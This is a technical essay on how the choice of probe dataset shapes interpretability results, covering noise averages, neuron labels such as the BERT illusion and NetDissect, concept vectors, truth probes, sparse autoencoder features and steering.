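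| 3. The same noise around individual photographs | 1 | centre |
| 4. Binary white noise with the same σ | 1 | radial symmetry |
| 5. Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of photographs | 1 | correlations |
| 6. Photographs | 5 | non-Gaussian structure |

(Probe 5 should have the same total variance as probe 1, so that its size doesn't change as well.)

For each type of probe, the experimenter would compute both the whitened response-weighted average and the mean gradient. Backpropagation, which supplies gradients during training, gives the exact gradient at almost any input. With Gaussian probes, the two results should agree apart from sampling error. If they still disagree for binary noise or photographs after enough samples, the whitened average is a biased estimate of the mean gradient. If the mean gradient changes direction between types of probe, the unit behaves differently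 in different regions of input space.

First-layer units would serve as a check, since their gradients can change in size but not in direction. Splitting each set of inputs in half and comparing the two estimates would show how large an angle sampling error alone produces. This error grows with image size. For an on–off unit that has one filter and is active for half of the inputs, Paninski's formula implies an error of about 6° after a million white-noise images of 32 by 32 colour pixels, and about 35° after the same number of images of 224 by 224 pixels. Mean gradients usually need far fewer samples.

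The experimenter would also have to report how often each probe activated each unit, so that the results include units that don't respond to noise. The number of units shouldn't be an obstacle, since Srivastava and Eckstein analysed the responses of 180,000 units in each of ten networks in *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network that Learns to Covertly Attend*. Those networks were trained on noisy images, as were some of Jang and colleagues' networks. Running the series on matched networks trained with and without noise would show whether training on noise makes the averages depend less on the probe.

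## Naming units from the images or text that activate them

A noise average is a picture that someone still has to interpret, and averaging sentences doesn't produce a readable sentence. Researchers who want to describe in words what a unit responds to therefore usually run photographs or text through the network instead, find the items that activate the unit most, and look for what those items have in common. The dataset is the probe distribution in this method, so the label may depend on the dataset just as the average depends on the noise.

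### How a unit gets its label

The simplest method is for a person to look at the dataset items that activate a unit most, called its top-activating examples, and name the pattern they share. A model can also name the pattern. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which learned from human captions how to write such descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activate a unit most and asking for their shared theme.

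NetDissect, the method of *Network Dissection* (2017), instead chooses the label from a fixed list. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which most concepts have outlines drawn around them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counts 1,197 concepts, and a pixel on a black cat's leg can have the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. NetDissect marks the pixels where the unit's activation is high and measures how well they overlap with each concept:

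IoU = (pixels both active and in the concept) / (pixels active, in the concept, or both)

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) summarises the rule that a unit counts as a detector of a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's active area and the concept's area exceeds a threshold. The usual threshold is 0.04, which is lenient. If the two areas are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that each shares less than 8% of its pixels with the other.

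Both methods are close relatives of the response-triggered average. Suppose we count a response as 1 if the activation exceeds a threshold t and as 0 otherwise. The average is then the mean of the inputs that exceed the threshold, and those inputs have the density

p(x | f(x) > t) = p(x) / P(f(x) > t)

wherever f(x) > t, and zero elsewhere. A list of top-activating examples is a sample from this density with a very high t. The unit determines which inputs qualify, but p(x) determines how common each kind of qualifying input is.

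Unlike an average, a label comes from the extreme tail of the activations. The ten highest activations in a dataset of 164,246 sentences are the top 0.006%, and they can suggest a different feature from the average even when both use the same inputs. For the earlier unit f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − 2), probed with Gaussian white noise of σ = 1, the average points 5° from the x₁ axis, so x₂ hardly seems to matter. But in a sample of 100,000 inputs, about nine of the ten highest activations come from inputs with x₂ above 2, typically near (1.8, 3.5). Someone who looked only at those ten would conclude that the unit mainly responds to x₂.

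The other difference is that a person or a model has to put the examples into words, and there is no equivalent of whitening for this step. In the earlier three-pixel example, the unit responds only to the middle pixel, and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.8. If the inputs are Gaussian and the middle pixel has a value of 4, the end pixels average 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the top examples will all show a bright bar three pixels wide. With a correlation of −0.8, they would show a bright pixel between two dark ones. A label based on either pattern would fit the examples but misdescribe the unit, because the end pixels don't affect its response.

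### Unit 221 of BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the choice of dataset can matter in a real network. They studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 activations in its final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through it without further training, and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given unit.

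The Quora questions that activated unit 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events such as an air battle in September 1940. The top sentences from a collection of novels described somebody taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A reader who saw any one of these lists could have named the unit with some confidence.

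To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen unit, the top-activating sentences for a random direction (a random weighted sum of all 768 activations), or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

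| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Mean sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns are therefore mostly real properties of the sentences, but they changed with the dataset, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across the four datasets. The top sentences for random directions also looked as meaningful as those for units, even though training gives a random direction no particular role. A clear pattern in one dataset is thus very weak evidence that the unit has a special function.

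The average of 2.5 lacks a control, though, because Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report how many patterns annotators find when all the lists for a unit come from different parts of the same dataset. Some of the variation may come from the small lists or from the annotators, one of whom found 0.56 patterns per direction while another found 1.6.

### Why every dataset gives a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. Each sentence is a point in a space with 768 axes, one for each unit, and the sentences that activate a unit most are the points furthest along its axis.

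The four datasets occupy different parts of this space, and a linear classifier could separate them with high accuracy. The points furthest along the axis therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences in each neighbourhood tend to share a theme, even if the theme is unrelated to the axis. As in the three-pixel example with the bright bar, the unit's value depends on one coordinate, but the points with a high value on it have other things in common.

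To test the second part of the explanation, they compared the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the whole space. The two distributions overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (a mean score of 0.026) than when they hadn't (0.010). A score of 1 would mean identical distributions, so even the sets with a pattern were far from pure neighbourhoods. The difference supports the explanation but doesn't show that neighbourhoods account for every pattern.

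A few odd sentences activated many units at once, but they don't seem to fully explain the effect, which persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 1%, and even 10%, of the Quora questions. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 units, and the most unusual 1% of questions supplied 48% of all the top activations.

### Two sets of labels from NetDissect

The same thing can happen with images and a fixed list of concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied NetDissect to a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both parts of Broden. Of the 512 units in the last hidden layer, 123 passed the 0.04 threshold with both datasets. The other 389 had no label from at least one dataset.

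About half of the 123 units got very different labels. The number is 60 (49%) in the paper's main text and 69 (56%) in the supplement, with no explanation for the discrepancy. The count depends on a judgement about which labels are similar, and Ramaswamy and colleagues did not count pairs such as "plant" and "potted plant" as different.

These units may have several meanings, and each dataset may have revealed a different one. In that case both labels would be correct but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring each label on the other dataset too. The table shows four of the 69 units.

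| Unit | ADE20k label | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal | Pascal label | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | horse | 0.011 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV monitor | 0.000 | 0.086 |
| 337 | water | 0.072 | 0.053 | boat | 0.031 | 0.109 |

Only seven labels scored above 0.04 on the other dataset, including "water" for unit 337. Ramaswamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanation is not that units have several meanings.

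However, the check can easily miss a second meaning, because IoU also depends on how common a concept is. If a unit responds to every pool table and every horse and to nothing else, and horses make up 2% of the area that activates it, its IoU for "horse" is 0.02, which is below the threshold. Frequencies differ this much between the two datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. A better check would measure the share of horse pixels that activate the unit.

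Sampling error is a less likely explanation. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew 100 random resamples from one dataset and used each to label units of another image classifier. In the examples they show, NetDissect's labels were fairly stable, more so than CLIP-Dissect's. They also prove that the error in the measured similarity between a unit and a concept shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of images. But this error is relative to the similarity under the distribution that supplied the images. More Pascal images bring us closer to the best label for Pascal, which may still be the wrong label for ADE20k.

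### Is the problem only in the top activations?

The labels may go wrong because people look only at the highest activations, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) argues about the BERT result. The paper treats evaluating a label as comparing two lists, one giving the unit's activation for every input and the other stating whether the label fits that input. Someone who inspects only top-activating examples measures how often the label fits when the unit is active, which the paper calls recall, but not how often the unit is active when the label fits.

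One example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is active for the dogs and the cat. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three of those pictures, so both labels have a recall of 1. Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal", because "animal" also fits the three pictures that don't activate the unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures by corrupting correct labels. In one test they removed half of the inputs that a label fitted, and in the other they added as many wrong inputs at random. A good measure should fall in both tests. Recall never fell when they added wrong inputs. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests.

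Many researchers save money by computing the correlation on a sample that is half top-activating examples and half random ones, but this shortcut also failed. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 inputs show animals, and a unit responds only to 100 of these, all of which show dogs. In a sample of 25 top examples and 25 random ones, "animal" fits all the top examples and probably none of the random ones. It therefore looks like an excellent label, although only a tenth of the animal inputs activate the unit.

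These are good reasons to look beyond the top examples, but the labels still depend on the dataset. About half of NetDissect's labels changed between ADE20k and Pascal, even though it uses IoU, which passed both tests.

In a second test in the BERT study, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a method that requires no annotator. They divided the sentences of each dataset into five groups by a unit's activation, from lowest to highest, and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, so most of these relationships depend on the dataset, even across the full range of activations.

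But some of them do hold generally. In about 1.6% of the pairs, the frequency changed in the same direction in all four datasets, compared with about 0.06% expected from the individual datasets' figures if the datasets were unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise conclude that BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, and that lists of top sentences are a poor way to find them.

No measure can account for inputs that the dataset lacks. If Quora questions rarely begin with a date, scoring the label "questions about songs" on Quora will not reveal that unit 221 also responds to dated events. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend confirming labels on several datasets.

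### Units that seem consistent

Descriptions of some units may be less vulnerable to the choice of probe dataset than descriptions of the units in BERT. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied units that help to predict one particular word in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They found these units from their output weights, which match the model's internal code for the word. This part of the description doesn't depend on a probe dataset, because a unit whose output weights match "number" will push the model towards predicting "number" in any text.

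Neo and colleagues argue that these units should behave consistently, and note that they used the Pile, a mixture of books, code, academic writing and other text. Each of the 50 sets of top-activating prompts they checked contained prompts from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and typically four.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because it shows only that several kinds of text can activate a unit strongly. Someone who labelled the unit separately from each kind might still choose different labels. Neo and colleagues also found that different contexts, including rankings ("number one") and identification numbers ("passport number"), activate the "number" unit through different parts of the network. Someone labelling it from a dataset of music charts might well choose a different label from someone using a dataset of official forms. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they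 looked only at the highest activations and that the illusion could still occur if those came from one kind of text.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction has one activation per input, so it is also a unit, although researchers usually call it a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, describes features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some responded to the same concept in both text and images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. One responded both to discussions of security vulnerabilities and to code that contained them.

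A neighbourhood of similar sentences seems unlikely to produce a match between text and images by accident, so these examples are good evidence that some units keep their meaning when the inputs change greatly. The examples don't show how many units do this, and the researchers call the observations very preliminary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) adds that a feature may detect a new concept accurately while covering only part of it.

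### Should the probe data resemble the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing probe images similar to the network's training images. To measure the similarity, they suggest retraining the network's last layer on the probe images, using the network's original predictions as the correct answers, and checking how many of those predictions it reproduces. The retrained scene classifier reproduced 75.7% on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. A bird classifier tested on images much like its training data reproduced 89.3%. By this measure, ADE20k is closer than Pascal to the scene classifier's training images, so "pool table" is a better label for unit 239 than "horse".

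The advice is sensible if we want to know what a unit usually does in the situations for which the network was trained. Following it would give everyone the same p(x), but the label would still depend on p(x). It also doesn't settle the BERT case. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, and two of the three lists for unit 221 came from text much like that, yet they still led to different labels. When the training data is a mixture, the label can depend on which part is used.

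A label based on typical training data is also least reliable for unusual inputs, which are often the ones people want explained. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* takes its labels only from ordinary training images, but uses them to explain why other images are unlike the training images.

### Automated labels on new text

Language models now write and test most labels, because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the usual procedure. One model reads text that activates a feature and writes a label. A model then uses the label to predict the feature's activations on other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that existing labels for features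 of Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.3 out of 100 on a test of this kind.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such scores hold up when the text changes. They used about 250 features at a time from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four sources of text: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code from GitHub. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. "Simulation" in the table is the correlation just described. "Detection" only asks whether a model can tell activating passages from others.

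| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random sample from one source | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The scores agree as poorly in the second row as in the first, which shows that a new sample from the same source is enough to reshuffle them. The first row is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that labels depend on the dataset. The BERT study lacks this kind of control. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that a feature may score differently on code than on Wikipedia because it is specific to one of them, but they doubt that this explains the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on each of those two datasets overlapped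 even less than chance would predict.

None of this shows in the average scores. Mean detection for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four sources, where 0.5 is chance. However, the study measures how reliable the scores are, not whether the meaning of a feature's label changes with the source. Different labels for the same feature remained similar by two automatic measures of meaning, but similar labels can still pick out different text.

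Another approach is to write new text that should activate the feature and see whether it does. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identifies eight features that never responded to the new text, though their labels scored above 0.9. For three of them, the test may be at fault, because the passages began with the words that should have activated the feature.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. One feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but text written to fit that label did not activate it. It responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another feature had a label about web development but responded to the programming language Dart. Both labels were too broad, as the pets example would suggest. The paper uses these cases to promote its own labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors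 are.

Even careful human labels often leave out the context in which a feature responds. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports only 235 different labels for 722 features that people labelled by hand. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 features. The annotators noted that some of these respond in algebra and others in scientific writing. A probe dataset without algebra would make the algebra features look inactive.

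*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an improved labelling procedure. The models that wrote the labels saw up to ten top-activating examples and five more from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. Other models then tested the labels on separate articles. The tests included difficult cases in which a similar feature was active but the labelled one was not. This addresses much of what Oikarinen and colleagues criticise, but it does not test whether the labels hold for a new kind of text.

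*Position* (2026) still lists the BERT illusion under an open problem and warns against explanations validated only on the distribution that produced them. A more direct test would repeat for text what Ramaswamy and colleagues did for images, by labelling the same features separately from several sources and scoring every label on every source. It would also need labels from two halves of the same source as a control. Suppose a label from Quora predicts a unit's activations on Wikipedia much worse than a label from Wikipedia does, while labels from the two halves of Wikipedia do equally well on new Wikipedia text. The gap between the Quora and Wikipedia labels would then be due to the source rather than the small number of examples.

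## Concept directions fitted to different datasets

A network may spread a concept over many units, so researchers also look for concepts in directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations. To fit such a direction, called a concept vector, they need examples with and without the concept. The dataset that supplies these examples is the probe distribution.

### The label-triggered average

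Let h be the list of activations that a layer produces for one example, and let y be 1 if the example contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest concept vector is the difference between the two mean activations, d = μ₁ − μ₀. If a share π of the examples contain the concept and μ is the overall mean, then

E[y(h − μ)] / E[y] = μ₁ − μ = (1 − π)d

The left-hand side is a response-triggered average, with the activations as the input and the label as the response. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to fit a linear probe, then multiplies d by the inverse covariance of the activations:

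v = C⁻¹d

This has the same form as the whitened average. (Textbooks use the covariance within each group rather than the overall covariance C, which changes the length of v but not its direction.) Most studies use logistic regression instead. With a strong penalty on large weights, the fitted direction approaches d. Without a penalty, it approaches v if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance.

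Reverse correlation can recover a filter because a neuron's spikes depend on the stimulus. A concept label, however, comes from a person who looked at the picture, and the network may not compute anything like it. If the label were a fixed function of w·h and the activations h were Gaussian with covariance C, the difference in class means d would be proportional to Cw, and whitening would recover w for any C. But if the concept shifts the activations by a fixed amount, d stays the same when C changes, so whitening makes the estimated direction depend on C.

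For example, suppose a dog in a picture raises a layer's first activation by 2, and grass raises the second by 2. Everything else adds a variance of 1 to each activation. The table gives the angle between each of the two "dog" vectors and the first axis in five datasets.

| Dog pictures with grass | Other pictures with grass | Correlation of other variation | Angle of d | Angle of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
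| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 31° | 20° |
| 20% | 80% | 0 | −31° | −20° |
| 50% | 50% | 0.8 | 0° | −22° |
| 50% | 50% | −0.8 | 0° | 22° |

All five rows use the same network. In the second dataset, grass raises the mean of the second activation by 1.6 in dog pictures and 0.4 in the others, so d = (2, 1.2). Whitening reduces the second component but doesn't eliminate it, because grass helps to predict dogs in that dataset. In the fourth, the second activation is unrelated to whether a picture shows a dog, but the linear probe still subtracts part of it to cancel variation that it shares with the first activation.

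*Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports a real case of the first effect in an ImageNet classifier, where the vector for "hedge" was linked to paths and roads because many of the hedges in the example pictures stood beside one. In an artificial dataset, the vectors for mutually exclusive concepts pointed partly away from each other, and less so when there were more concepts. The algebra predicts this. If k equally common, mutually exclusive concepts each shift the activations along their own perpendicular axis, the cosine between any two difference vectors is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three concepts and −0.11 for ten.

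### Thirty-two concepts in ADE20k and Pascal

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that unit labels changed between ADE20k and Pascal. They also fitted concept vectors for 32 concepts to both datasets, using logistic regression on the last hidden layer of the same scene classifier. Each concept occurs in at least 1% of the images.

The vectors classified images from their own dataset well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. (AUC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance.) Yet the two vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.087, according to a figure and the full list in the supplement. The main text reports 0.078. The values range from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". Random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative.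 Since 29 of the 32 values are positive, the paired vectors have a little in common.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets cause the difference, and point out that some concepts are much more common in one than in the other. By the algebra above, a change in frequency alone would leave d unchanged and alter only the length of v. A more likely cause is a difference in what appears alongside the concept. They note, for instance, that bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

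The paper doesn't report how similar two vectors are when both are fitted to the same dataset, such as to separate halves of ADE20k. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the difference between datasets is sampling error, which can greatly lower the cosine without hurting classification. For example, two linear probes might both give a weight of 1 to a direction in which the activations have a standard deviation of 1. Each probe's remaining weights form a vector of length 3, spread over many directions in which the standard deviation is only 0.05. The data barely constrain these remaining weights, so they are mostly noise and roughly perpendicular between the two probes. The cosine between the probes is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although their scores have a correlation of 0.98.

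If vectors fitted to separate halves of ADE20k also had a mean cosine near 0.1, we could learn nothing about the choice of dataset from the published figure. If their mean cosine were 0.8, most of the change would come from the dataset. The halves should contain about as many examples of each concept as Pascal does, because fewer examples give noisier vectors. Testing each vector on the other dataset's images would also help. Researchers usually evaluate linear probes for truth in language models in a similar way, by testing them on other datasets.

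### Do truth probes transfer?

These probes predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, or whether the model's own answer is correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained them on last-layer activations from Qwen 2.5 7B for seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well to each other's questions. Most other pairs had a cosine below 0.5 and transferred poorly.

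"Orthogonal" is a strong word here, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60° and random directions in the layer's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The main text also doesn't report the similarity between probes trained on two halves of one task's data. When Azizian and colleagues forced each probe to use few activations, the probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. But when several activations carry the same information, such a probe tends to use only one of them, and small changes in the data can change which one.

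*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found much better transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four. It failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. It also failed when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies.

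A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as each dataset's own probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions, and that training on one dataset fails to find them. However, a joint probe can work even if the model represents truth in unrelated ways across the datasets. If truth raises the first activation in one dataset and the second in another, the direction (1, 1) classifies both. Azizian and colleagues found that the sum of their seven separate probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven tasks. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh, which suggests that the joint probe was largely a mixture of task-specific directions. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions could be such mixtures too.

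They also found a better way to compare linear probes. Instead of the ordinary cosine, they weight the comparison by the covariance C of the test data:

uᵀCv / √(uᵀCu · vᵀCv)

This is the correlation between the scores that probes u and v give to the test examples. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a nearly perfect probe has to classify well. The 56% is a reason to interpret results like the 0.078 cautiously, since two vectors with a low cosine may still classify almost every example the same way.

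Transfer accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers only on the wording of statements. A classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers tend to come first in true statements. On the same transfer, Marks and Tegmark's (2023) difference-of-means probes were right 7% of the time with a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter one. Chance is 50%, so the smaller model's probe behaved much like the wording classifier.

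Something similar happens with negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0 on the negated versions, which means they separated true from false statements almost perfectly but with the sign reversed. One explanation is that these probes respond to whether terms such as "Paris" and "France" belong together, which matches the truth only in sentences without "not". Probes in the middle layers handled negation well, so the failure in early layers doesn't rule out a direction that works for both kinds of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

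*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites several other studies in which truth probes transferred weakly, and one in which even paraphrases and typos affected them. Training on varied datasets improved transfer.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on different text

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, but the dictionary of directions they learn still depends on the training text, because that text determines which activations they have to reconstruct.

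*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a February 2025 blog post, compares dictionaries of 12,288 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. A feature counts as matched if the other dictionary contains a similar enough direction.

| What differed | Features matched |
|---|---|
| Text: TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |
| Text: TinyStories or the Pile | 11% |
| Text: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
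| Text: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: the Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Random seed only | 55% |

TinyStories consists of simple synthetic stories, while the other three datasets are broad collections of mostly web text. This comparison is better evidence than the concept-vector result because its seed baseline shows that changing the text has a larger effect than changing the seed. Nearly half of the features still failed to match when only the seed changed. The comparison covers one small model, and all the percentages may be inflated because several features could match the same partner.

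*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a stricter rule that pairs features one to one. Two autoencoders trained on the same text in the same order, but with different seeds, shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M and 30% for a larger dictionary from Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in the Pythia dictionaries appeared in only one dictionary. Many of these features had labels that predicted their activations well, so another run may not find a feature even if its label is good.

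The features that change with the seed may matter less than we would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Removing the unstable ones barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their lower activity. Together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run. Similarly, when a neuron has two filters, the data can determine the plane they span but not which pair of axes in that plane are the filters. Nobody appears to have checked whether these subspaces also stay the same when the text changes.

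A fair comparison of texts must also use the same amount of training for each text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on samples from a single stream of web text and compared them with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% did after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already close to the reference. The order of the data also matters. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares two runs that started from identical weights and differed only in data order, and finds that 30% of their features matched by a strict criterion, a cosine above 0.9.

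The training text can determine whether a dictionary contains a useful direction. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders for the same small chat model, one trained on the Pile and the other on conversations with chatbots. It tests how well their features approximate the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. One feature from the chat dictionary approximated this direction better than 32 features from the Pile dictionary. The proposed explanation is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so a feature for them would add little to a dictionary of limited size. With only one autoencoder per dataset, some of the gap could be due to the random seed.

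A feature that detects a concept in one dataset may not detect it in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that they performed inconsistently on new datasets. Linear probes did better than these features within a dataset.

### Which direction does the network use?

Two different directions can predict the labels equally well. For example, if two activations are always equal in the data, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) classify every example identically, even though they are perpendicular. If the next layer uses only the first activation, then only (1, 0) affects the output, but no amount of labelled data from this distribution can show that.

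Ying and colleagues found a lot of this kind of redundancy. They fitted a probe to all their datasets, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what was left, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and all classified well across the datasets.

To find out which directions the network uses, an experimenter has to change the activations while the network runs. Ablation removes a direction v of length one, replacing h with h − (h·v)v. Steering adds a multiple of it, replacing h with h + αv. If F is the output of interest and α is small, steering changes it by approximately

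α v·∇F(h)

The effect depends on how far v points along the gradient of the later layers, which a probe fitted to labels never measures.

Ying and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions, measuring the ratio of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer to the probability it assigned to a wrong one. Steering with directions specific to one dataset raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which is an increase of about 5% in the ratio itself. The general truth direction, which classified the widest range of data, lowered the logarithm by 0.07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test covers only facts. Effects this small should also be compared with those of random directions of the same length, but the main text doesn't include that comparison.

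Steering may not single out one direction either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted directions to several kinds of refusal and found that they differed geometrically, but that steering along any of them made the model refuse more, including harmless requests. This can happen because, under the formula, any direction with a positive component along the gradient raises the output. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the gradient needs about twice the strength to have the same effect as the gradient direction. A successful test therefore shows that a direction overlaps with what the later layers respond to, but not that the direction describes this best.

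The results of steering tests also depend on the data. Weak steering with strength α along a direction v changes the output F by about α v·E[∇F] on average over a set of prompts. E[∇F] is the same mean gradient that reverse correlation with Gaussian noise estimates, and it may differ for another set of prompts. Strong steering can also produce activations that no real input would, for example by changing only one of two activations that are always equal.

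The vectors from ADE20k and Pascal would avoid these problems, because the last hidden layer feeds directly into the class scores. If a scene class has weights u, adding αv to that layer changes the class's score before the softmax by exactly α v·u for every image. Comparing v·u across all 365 classes would show whether the two vectors for "chair" raise the scores of the same scenes.
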